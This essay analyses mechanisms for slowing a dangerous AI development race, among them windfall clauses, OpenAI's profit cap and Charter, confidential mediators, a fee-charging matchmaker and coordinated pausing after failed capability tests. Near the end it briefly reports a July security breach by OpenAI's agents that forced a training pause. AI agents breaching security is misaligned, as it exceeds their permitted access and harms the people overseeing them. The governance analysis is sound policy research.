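Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the race between skill and precautions that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled. The winner gives away a fraction t of the prize. Every developer, whether it wins or loses, values each donated unit at v, where 1 is the value of keeping it and 0 is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are

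winner: 1 − t + tv

loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + tv

where e is enmity, as before. The difference between winning and losing is (1 − t)e, so it shrinks as the pledge grows. A runner-up then has less to gain from cutting its precautions to overtake the leader, and the leader can afford to be more careful.

The two bitter rivals from the earlier example (e = 1) have public capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If they value donated money half as much as their own (v = 0.5) and there is no clause, the chance of disaster is 80% and the leader's expected payoff is 0.2. If both pledge to donate 80% of the prize, the chance of disaster falls to 40% and the leader's expected payoff rises to 0.36. If both pledge 89%, the leader takes full precautions and expects 0.56, while its rival expects 0.44, up from 0 without a clause. This is the best pledge for the leader, even though it gives up most of the prize, because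 racing without a clause would probably have destroyed the prize.

The clause can also help developers that don't yet know their capabilities. If two of them expect to race with public capabilities, each expects a payoff of 0.29. If they pledge the whole prize, neither gains anything from winning, so both take full precautions and each receives v. Both should therefore sign if v is at least 0.29. With five such developers the race is more dangerous, and each should sign if v is at least 0.07. Bova and colleagues find that developers generally gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous.

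### Leaders who regret signing

A developer that signs alone gives up part of its prize while its rivals keep theirs. Bova and colleagues avoid this with an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every developer signs.

They also argue that the promise is credible because developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, but their formulas give less reason for confidence. A leader that has pledged everything prefers to keep the clause only if v is at least as high as the safety level it would have chosen without it. If the bitter rivals have capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4, the leader would take full precautions without the clause and expect a payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 under it. With v at 0.5, the leader would want to withdraw in about 56% of all possible pairs of capabilities. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.5, the figure is 72% if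 v is 0.6.

Bova and colleagues are more optimistic because they ask whether the leader would accept some clause once capabilities are public. It often would, but the pledge may be much smaller. A leader bound by the original pledge would need its rivals' permission to change it. The clause therefore needs a court or some other enforcer exactly when one developer is far ahead.

The calculation also assumes that winners and losers care equally about where the money goes. Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the winning company's managers might benefit most from the clause, which would give them a reason to hurry. If they could choose which causes to support, winning would bring them influence that the losers wouldn't get, so the gap between winning and losing would stay wide. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies influence the spending to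 encourage them to sign, but this could cancel some of the clause's effect on the race.

### What a signature reveals

Bova and colleagues don't model developers that know only their own capabilities, because a pledge would then act as a signal. AI developers are in this situation, and a simplified example shows what might happen.

Suppose two bitter rivals each know only their own capability, which lies between 0 and 2, and can pledge the whole prize. Suppose also that v is 0.5, that the clause takes effect only if both sign, and that a failed deal doesn't change how careful either is. Armstrong and colleagues showed that each would race with a safety level equal to half its capability.

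A developer's signature matters only if its rival also signs. Against a weaker rival, a developer with a capability of 1 would win the race, but its AI would work only half the time, so racing is worth 0.5 to it, the same as the clause. Stronger developers refuse and weaker ones sign, so the clause takes effect in a quarter of all possible pairs. These are the most dangerous pairs, with a 67% chance of disaster if they race. By removing that danger, the clause halves the average chance of disaster across all pairs, from 33% to 17%.

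So unlike the equal split, the clause doesn't collapse completely when developers privately know their strengths. Weak developers have good reason to sign because they would have to take such large risks to win. But signing reveals that a developer is in the weaker half, and its rival may respond. O'Keefe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the duty that managers owe to shareholders. The more likely a windfall is, the less willing managers should be to sign, so a signature is evidence that they don't expect one soon. A company trying to raise billions from investors may not want to signal that.

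O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a company with a better chance of a windfall could promise a smaller share, since the same promise costs it more. That would help satisfy the participation condition but would bring back the incentive for companies to exaggerate their leads.

### Racing towards an expected loss

In the bitter rivals' race, a developer loses only what it could have won. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds a further loss that falls on both players. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its AI is safe, and it receives the prize V minus a share S that goes to its rival. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

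first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Suppose the prize is 50, the AI is safe 70% of the time, each player loses 100 in a disaster, deployment costs 10 and the winner shares nothing. Going first is worth 35 − 30 − 10 = −5, and going second is worth −30. Each player would rather lose 5 than 30, so both rush. If each player lost 1,000 in a disaster, going first would be worth −275 and going second −300, so both would still rush.

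A player prefers going first to going second if V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), which is about 14 here. It profits from going first only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), or about 57. The suicide region lies between these values. A larger disaster widens the region because it raises only the upper limit.

Deployment benefits the two players together only if V is more than (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 100 here, since both of them suffer in a disaster. Closing the region means raising the point at which they rush from 14 to 100. There are two ways to do this:

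- **Sharing the prize.** Setting I/((1 − 2S)π) equal to the joint threshold gives S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D). In the example, this is 30/70, so the winner has to give its rival about 43% of the prize.
- **Private liability.** Suppose the player that deploys an unsafe AI also pays a penalty P. The point at which players rush becomes (I + (1 − π)P)/π when nothing is shared, and this equals the joint threshold when P = 2D, or 200 in the example. The first to deploy then counts its rival's loss as well as its own.

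No company could pay a penalty of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. The paper therefore suggests that a company deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region, though a company might forfeit it for a large enough prize. The paper recommends using liability and prize-sharing together. Its formulas include only the two players' losses, and a rule that also included everyone else's would have to be stricter.

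The loss cancels only because each player assumes that its rival will deploy if it doesn't, and that the danger will be the same either way. If both held back, each would get 0 instead of −5. Roussel and colleagues found that the size of the disaster does matter when players decide whether to keep a mutual pause.

The loss also stops cancelling if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own AI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 60% chance. Going first then seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would rush to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

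### Paying rivals or paying the public

In the suicide-region model, S is the share that goes to the rival, while O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to the public. Giving money to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by making winning worth less and losing worth more. Giving it to the public only makes winning worth less, unless developers care how it is spent. To close the region in the example, the winner would have to give the public 86% of the prize, twice the 43% it would have to give its rival.

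The choice also affects who signs. In the worked example, a rule cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 10%. The table shows what developers who care only about their own money expect if the rule also requires the winner to pay out 20 or 50:

| Win chance | Racing | 20 to the rival | 20 to the public | 50 to the rival | 50 to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 61 | 58 | 45 | 36 |
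| 50% | 35 | 45 | 36 | 45 | 23 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 14.4 | 45 | 9 |
| Gain from winning instead of losing | 100 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 50 |

All three developers accept a payment of 20 to the public. With a win chance of p and a payment of g, signing is worth 0.9 × p × (100 − g) and racing is worth 0.7 × p × 100. The win chance cancels, so every developer accepts any payment up to about 22, whatever its lead. Developers don't have to report their leads and gain nothing by lying about them. On the scale that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, a company would owe more than 22% of its profit once that profit exceeds about 11.5% of world output.

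Every developer would also agree to pay its rival up to 22. Whether a developer would agree to pay more depends on its lead. The leader with an 80% chance of winning would pay up to about 30, and a developer at even odds would accept an equal split.

A public payment of 20 still leaves the winner 80 better off than the loser, so the payment alone seems very unlikely to cut the danger from 30% to 10%. It would have to accompany a rule that limits speed or requires safety work. The payment would then share the gains with people who also bear the danger, and most of the reduction in danger would come from the rule.

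### Holding the winner to its promise

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look hard for a way to avoid paying. It could move its profits to a subsidiary, pay them to shareholders first, or sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could prevent this. The clause could cover the whole corporate group, a company can't legally pay dividends with money it owes, and the proceeds of a sale would count as profit.

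They are less sure that the law could be enforced against such a powerful company. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would help the company in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the remedies an English court might order after a breach, such as damages or an order to perform the promise, are a weak point of the clause.

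### The cap that OpenAI removed

None of the main developers appears to have signed a windfall clause like the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. OpenAI came closest. In 2019 it set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn only a limited return and any excess belonged to the original nonprofit. Fortune (2019) reported a cap of 100 times the investment for the first backers, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple.

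OpenAI abolished its profit caps in October 2025, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported. All shareholders now hold ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received 26% of it. Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors have the rest. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

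Whether the public gets more from the profit cap or the nonprofit's stake depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at ten times that amount. If the company paid out $100 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $26 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares brought. The change gave up most of the public's claim in the extreme case for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the value transferred from the nonprofit in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

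The Foundation gained money it can use sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion, initially to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year.

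OpenAI made the change while it was raising money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had planned to invest $30 billion but could have cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, eWeek reported. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that investors would prefer companies without a windfall clause. One case can't prove them right, but it shows how a promise to share profits can come under pressure as large profits become more likely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). A public offering would bring in shareholders who had never agreed to a cap.

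The new structure also gives the Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, a direct financial interest in OpenAI staying ahead. Under the cap, the Foundation would have earned little until OpenAI became enormously profitable. Now it gains from every increase in the company's value.

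## Promising to join the leader, and finding out who leads

A windfall clause shares the proceeds of the race but lets it continue. OpenAI once made a more drastic promise. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The software developer Simon Willison (2026) dates the Charter to April 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory.

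Such a promise could do a lot of good. In the worked example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 56 from racing and its rival expects 14. If the rival stops and helps, and the danger falls from 30% to 10%, the two have an expected 90 to share. Both gain as long as the helper gets between about 16% and 38% of the prize. OpenAI didn't ask for any share. It wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, so in the terms of the earlier race models it claimed to have no enmity. A developer that doesn't mind who wins should prefer to help, because helping raises the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 90%.

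### What remains of the promise

The promise came under strain within about a year. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put it at the top of his list of safety demands when Microsoft was negotiating its 2019 investment, according to Tech Brew. Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, according to the *New Yorker* account that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. That provision would have made the promise worth little, because Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from joining a rival.

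OpenAI continued to cite the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listing it with the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, but the clause survived because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the Charter a condition of not objecting. OpenAI's company has to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, lists the same commitment.

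It is unclear how much this binds OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes the concession but points out that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't. California could presumably object if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would have a harder time proving that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the Charter gives only a "typical" triggering condition and nobody has negotiated the terms.

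In April 2026 Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published a new list without the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside. But the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026.

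Even if OpenAI sincerely meant its promise to join the leader, somebody would have to decide that another project was ahead, that it had a better than even chance of success, and that its values were good enough. The Charter doesn't specify who decides, so OpenAI would have to, and it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. A company in that position tends to overrate its own lead, for the reasons given at the start. If rivals made matching promises, each company's promise would take effect only after that company admitted it was behind.

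### Why a weak developer claims to be strong

Suppose each of two developers is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. A strong developer beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two of the same kind have even odds. As in the worked example, the prize is 100, and the chance of disaster is 30% in a race and 10% under a rule.

A strong developer is as likely to face a strong rival as a weak one, so it wins 65% of the races that don't end in disaster, and its expected payoff is 0.7 × 65 = 45.5. A weak developer wins 35% of them, and its expected payoff is 24.5.

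Dividing the prize according to what each developer reports about its own strength fails because weak developers gain by lying. Under this rule, the split is 80/20 in favor of the strong developer if the reports differ and 50/50 if they match. If both are honest, a strong developer expects 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 and a weak one 31.5, so both do better than by racing. But a weak developer that claims to be strong expects 58.5, a gain of 27, and a weak rival has the same incentive. Once every weak developer lies, every split is 50/50. A strong developer then expects 45, so it would rather race, where it expects 45.5.

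A rule modelled on the Charter, in which the weaker developer stops and gets nothing, increases the temptation to lie. Inspectors would help. If a developer caught in a false claim lost its whole share, and its rival was honest, inspectors would have to expose at least 46% of lies to make honesty the better choice. The companies haven't yet given outsiders that much access, though some 2026 proposals would put evaluators inside them.

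A simpler solution is a rule that doesn't ask developers how strong they are. A strong developer rejects a flat equal split by only half a unit, since the split is worth 45 to it and refusing is worth 45.5. If better safety work cut the chance of disaster under the rule from 10% to 8%, the split would be worth 46, and strong and weak developers could both sign it, which no questionnaire can achieve in this example.

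A strong developer should sign only if it expects other strong developers to sign too. If it expects them to refuse, its signature matters only when the rival is weak, and then it would do better to race, which gets it 56. So the flat split needs some way to assure developers that the others will sign. It also works only if strength doesn't matter too much. If a strong developer beat a weak one 90% of the time, the danger under the rule would have to fall to 2%. If it won more than about 93% of the time, the flat split would fail even under a perfectly safe rule.

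### Why a cleverer questionnaire won't help

Any result that an elaborate scheme can achieve, with deposits or several rounds of bidding, can also be achieved by a rule that simply asks each developer whether it is strong or weak and gives it no reason to lie. This is the *revelation principle*, usually credited to the economist Roger Myerson. Given any scheme, we can work out how a strong and a weak developer would each play it, then replace it with a referee who asks each developer its type and makes the moves that type would have made. Lying to the referee amounts to playing the original scheme as the other type would. Each developer could already have done that and chose not to, so it has no reason to lie now. To show that no scheme can draw out the truth at the original 10%, it is therefore enough to check the rules that ask directly and give developers no reason to lie.

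Under any rule that always prevents the race, each developer gets a share of the prize, and a given share is worth the same to a strong developer as to a weak one. If reporting "strong" brought a larger share on average, weak developers would report it too, so an honest rule has to give both types the same average share. In the example, each developer has to expect at least 45.5 when it is strong, which makes 91 in total, but the two have only 90 between them. No honest rule can therefore always prevent the race. Either the danger has to fall to 9% or lower, or the rule has to let the developers race some of the time or use something that the two types value differently.

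### An asset that only one of them should own

That last possibility is the subject of a well-known theorem about dissolving partnerships. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) asked when partners can transfer a jointly owned asset to whichever of them values it most. Their examples include a divorcing couple's house and a group of towns that need one waste dump. Each partner privately knows what the asset is worth to it. All partners must be willing to take part and to report their values truthfully, and no money comes from outside the partnership.

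The answer turns on who owns how much at the start. Suppose there are two partners, and the value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The asset can always go to the right partner if each starts with between about 21% and 79% of it. (The exact test is that the squares of the two shares add up to no more than two-thirds.)

Two equal partners each submit a sealed bid. The higher bidder takes the whole asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. A partner who values the asset at v does best to bid v²/200 if the other partner follows the same rule. Partners with values of 80 and 40 would therefore bid 32 and 8. The first pays 24 for the whole asset and is left with a net value of 56, compared with 40 for its half share. The second receives 24 for a half share it valued at 20. If the shares are unequal, the procedure also needs a side payment in advance to compensate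 the larger owner.

Equal shares help because they roughly balance a seller's temptation to exaggerate what the asset is worth to it against a buyer's temptation to understate it. A half-owner will either sell its own half or buy the other one, so it faces both temptations about equally. An owner of 95% will either sell nearly the whole asset or buy the last 5%. It has much more to gain from a high selling price than from a low buying price, so it is tempted to exaggerate.

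Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had studied the extreme case in 1983, with one owner and one possible buyer. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the owner does, unless an outsider subsidises it. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the owner's.

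Cramton and colleagues had in mind American regulators' plan to give away mobile telephone licences by lottery. The winner would be the sole owner, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem would hinder any resale. The applicants would do better to treat their equal chances in the draw as equal shares and bid for the licence among themselves beforehand. AI developers that had agreed to draw lots for the right to build the next generation of models could likewise bid for that right before the draw. The losing bidders would be paid to stop, a payment OpenAI did not ask for in its Charter.

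On the worked example's numbers, the developers could strike the bargain even if one of them were certain to win the race. The theorem rules out a bargain when the squares of the developers' shares add up to more than two-thirds, and an 80/20 split is just over that limit, at 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. But the theorem assumes that a partner who refuses keeps its share. In the example, a developer that refuses has to race, which leaves only 70 to compete for instead of 90. Its fallback is therefore worth seven-ninths as much, which shrinks the squares to about 60% of their original size, so their sum is always below two-thirds.

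The theorem relies on two assumptions that don't hold for AI. The first is that what one partner privately knows doesn't affect what the other would get. A developer's hidden lead does affect what its rivals would get, because it determines how the race would go if the deal fell through. The second is that the partners have enough money to pay for what they buy. No developer has the cash to buy its rivals out of a prize worth trillions, and if it paid with a share of future profits, the deal would again depend on the winner keeping its promise.

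The theorem is less demanding than the method of rivals' reports in one respect, because it needs only two developers and its test is easier to pass with more. The share of possible ownership divisions that pass rises from 58% with two partners to 93% with four.

### Paying the leader for what it knows

Under OpenAI's promise, the laggard would help the leader. Joint research ventures often need the reverse, because the partner that knows most has to share its knowledge with the others. In 1992 the economists Sudipto Bhattacharya, Jacob Glazer and David Sappington studied ventures whose members first share private knowledge and then do research separately. They looked for licence fees that would get members to share everything and still work hard afterwards.

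In the running example, the leader needs a fee to share its knowledge. Suppose the 80% leader tells its rival everything, so that they are even. If they go on racing, the leader's prospects fall from 56 to 35 and the rival's rise from 14 to 35. The leader would want at least 21 for its knowledge, and the rival would pay at most 21, so neither can gain from a deal. Now suppose they also adopt the rule that cuts the danger to 10% and splits the prize equally. Before any fee, the leader's prospects fall from 56 to 45 and the rival's rise from 14 to 45. Any fee between 11 and 31 then leaves both better off than if the leader had kept its knowledge and they had raced.

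The fee has to depend on how much the leader knows, but lying about this is harder here than in a questionnaire, because a developer can't hand over a discovery it hasn't made. If the rival pays on delivery, a weak developer can't collect a strong developer's fee. A developer could still be tempted to sell its second-best ideas and hide the best. Sharing is also hard to undo. If the venture broke up after a year, its members would go back to racing as close rivals, which is the most dangerous position in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when capabilities are public.

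### What a refusal gives away

So far, each developer has decided whether to accept a rule by comparing it with a race whose dangers are fixed. But a refusal gives the others information about the developer that refuses, which may change the race that follows. In *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1995), Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey argued that the participation condition has to account for what the others will conclude about anyone who refuses.

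In the two-type example, only a strong developer would turn down the flat split, so a refusal reveals that a developer is strong. Suppose its rival responds by cutting corners, which raises the chance of disaster in the race from 30% to 31%. Racing is then worth 0.69 × 65 = 44.85 to the strong developer, less than the 45 from the flat split, so it signs. One percentage point is enough because racing was worth only 45.5 before.

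The rival might instead give up hope and take more care. If that cut the chance of disaster to 25%, refusing would be worth 48.75. Khrushchev was counting on that sort of reaction when he boasted about his missiles. So whether developers sign a rule can depend on whether they expect laggards to panic or give up. Race models differ on this, and even the same model gives both answers, depending on the size of the gap.

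### A go-between that can keep a secret

A *go-between* is a trusted third party that receives confidential reports, passes on only a recommendation, and cannot make anyone comply. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) modeled two countries that each privately know whether they are strong or weak. They found that this kind of mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

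Their model fits the two-type example closely, with a race in place of a war. At the original 10% danger, their method gives the following instructions to a go-between that has heard both developers in private:

| Reports | What the go-between does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 62/38 for the strong one 26% of the time, and otherwise an equal split |
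| Both strong | Recommends an equal split 82% of the time, and otherwise walks away, so that they race |

A weak developer that claimed to be strong would sometimes collect 62% of the prize, but the go-between might also walk out and leave it in a race with a rival that really is strong, where it expects only 14. The percentages make these effects balance exactly, so it gains nothing by lying.

A strong developer accepts 62% of the prize because that is worth 56, as much as racing against a weak rival. It also accepts an equal split, because it can't tell from the offer whether its rival is weak (a 48% chance) or strong (52%), and racing is worth 45 on average, the same as the split. It would refuse if it knew that the rival was weak, so the go-between has to meet the developers separately and keep what it hears to itself. Hörner and colleagues compare this to Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy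 in the Middle East in the 1970s.

Without a go-between, the developers could announce their types to each other at the same time. Every strong developer that faced a weak one would then insist on 62%, which makes lying more attractive. To deter weak developers from lying, two developers that both claimed to be strong would have to race 71% of the time. The table compares the options.

| | Strong developer expects | Weak developer expects | Chance of a race | Chance of disaster |
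|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 45.5 | 24.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Flat split, 10% danger | 45.5 | 29.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Open announcements | 47 | 39.5 | 18% | 14% |
| Go-between | 45.5 | 43.6 | 4.5% | 11% |
| Flat split, 8% danger | 46 | 46 | 0% | 8% |

Apart from the flat split that everyone signs, the go-between also reduces the reward for being strong the most. A strong developer expects 21 more than a weak one in a race, about 7 more with open announcements, and less than 2 more with a go-between. Developers that expect mediation therefore have less reason to rush for a stronger position before the talks begin.

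The hard part for the mediator is walking away when both developers have said they are strong. The mediator then knows that a race would be dangerous and that both would accept an equal split, so anyone who cares about safety would want to propose one. But if developers expect that proposal, weak ones will claim to be strong and the scheme will fail. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. An AI safety institute would probably struggle to walk away, since its purpose is to prevent races. A private mediator with a reputation to protect might do better.

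The model also ends when both sides accept, so it doesn't cover whether they comply. Two countries that have divided a territory can see whether the other's troops have left, but a developer could accept the recommendation and keep racing in secret. The go-between would also need to know the odds, including how often a strong developer beats a weak one, and the developers themselves dispute those numbers.

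Hörner and colleagues cite a count in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards. This shows that governments find mediators useful, but not that confidential reports are the reason.

### A matchmaker that charges a fee

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposed a different sort of go-between for AI developers. The matchmaker would find pairs of labs that could profit from sharing computing power, data or designs, arrange the deal and check that both kept to it. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the fees on AI safety research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others.

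Kapelko starts from the suicide region, the range of prizes for which developers rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. The region shrinks as AI becomes more likely to be safe, and the matchmaker's fund is supposed to raise that likelihood. Labs would join because they would gain from it. Suppose a partnership would add 20 to the combined value of two labs, but arranging it themselves would cost them 22 in lawyers, negotiations and checking up on each other, so they don't do it. If the matchmaker arranges it for 8, each lab gains 6.

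Sharing resources speeds the labs up, which is dangerous in itself, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra expected damage. This is sound in principle, but it may put labs off. In his formulas both the gain from a deal and the fee are proportional to how much the partnership helps the two labs, so that factor drops out. The labs will pay only if their average value is more than

D × λe^(−λτ)/μ,

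where D is the cost of a disaster, λ is the rate at which safety research makes AI safe, τ is how long that research goes on before deployment, and μ is the growth rate of the labs' value. Take some invented figures: λ = 0.1 a year, τ = 5 years and μ = 0.5 a year. Two labs worth 50 each would pay the fee if a disaster cost up to about 410, and refuse above that. A global catastrophe would cost far more than eight times the value of an AI company. If the fee covers everyone's losses, the labs will probably stay away and the fund will stay empty. If it covers only the labs' own losses, they will join, and the people outside the deal will bear a risk that nobody has paid for.

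The proof that the suicide region eventually closes also assumes that the winner already gives its rival part of the prize. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and the rival receives 20% of the prize. The region then closes once the AI is about 97% safe. If the rival receives nothing, the region stays open until the AI is perfectly safe. So the matchmaker would still need to be combined with something like a windfall clause.

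Labs that have met through the matchmaker might also deal directly the next time to save the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding them from all later deals, a threat that has worked among diamond traders, who deal with each other for decades. In a race with a decisive prize, the threat is weakest at the end, when it matters most, because a developer that expects to win the whole prize within a year will have no use for later deals.

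Kapelko gives the most attention to leakage, because research meant to make AI safer often also makes it more capable. If too much of the fund's work does this, each extra deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, and he proves that adding deals then can't rescue the scheme. In the stricter version of his model, any leakage means that enough deals make matters worse. He would therefore pay only for projects whose results are measurably unrelated to general ability, though he admits there is no agreed test for this yet. Even without leakage, doubling the number of deals cuts the waiting time by only about 30%, so the matchmaker would have to start well before anyone is close to the prize.

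The proposal does little to reveal who leads. Each lab declares what it has to share, and the partners split the gain equally regardless of how much each contributes. A leader that contributes more than its partner therefore has reason to hold back its best work, and the scheme has no way to detect this. The matchmaker could probably tolerate this, because it can sell introductions without knowing who is ahead, but it would lose the deals that matter most.

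One recent case supports Kapelko's assumption that labs find it hard to cooperate directly. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped a plan to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. One failed deal is weak evidence, though, and a matchmaker can only remove obstacles that come from paperwork and mistrust.

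A matchmaker might also create a legal problem. Four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under American antitrust law for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI, and they based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). A matchmaker would bring the same competitors together regularly and exclude any that secretly made deals without it. Unless the government granted an exemption, its lawyers might advise it not to open.

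## Promising to pause if rivals pause

OpenAI's promise to help the leader could take effect only if someone established who the leader was. A promise to pause if rivals pause requires less, because every developer stops where it is and nobody has to concede the race or say who was winning.

### What the companies have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." On another panel, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports both exchanges, along with Amodei's caveat that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

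In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause, according to Axios. Anthropic wrote that if developers could check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others "at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner". Anthropic was predicting what it would do, not committing to it. The petition that employees of the leading companies signed in July is more cautious. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause."

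From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, and one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

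Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with looser safeguards and will tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also mention that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to stop. This incentive clearly breaches the truthful-reporting condition.

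### A pause triggered by a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to decide when all developers should stop. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The other developers receive a warning and also stop work on similar models. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and makes it safer. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

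The scheme has four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so.
- The developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions.
- Each developer hires the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells everyone when one fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so it is tempted to hide a bad result. If its rivals pause too, it keeps its position and has less reason to hide the result. But a developer that has fallen behind could then falsely report a failure in order to make the leader pause. Its own work would stop too, which limits the gain, but it might accept that if it expected to lose. The version with a shared auditor guards best against both kinds of dishonesty, provided that the developers can't choose which models the auditor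 sees.

Parts of the idea have caught on. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's first one, according to Williams and Freund. Individual pauses are rarer, though Axios reports that Altman said the July security breach by OpenAI's agents forced the company to pause its training. No group of developers appears to have adopted coordinated pausing. In 2023 a separate open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training their largest models for six months, whatever the tests showed. It got tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow. He adds that competition law makes the firmer versions of coordinated pausing riskier.

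### Two firms that can see each other stop

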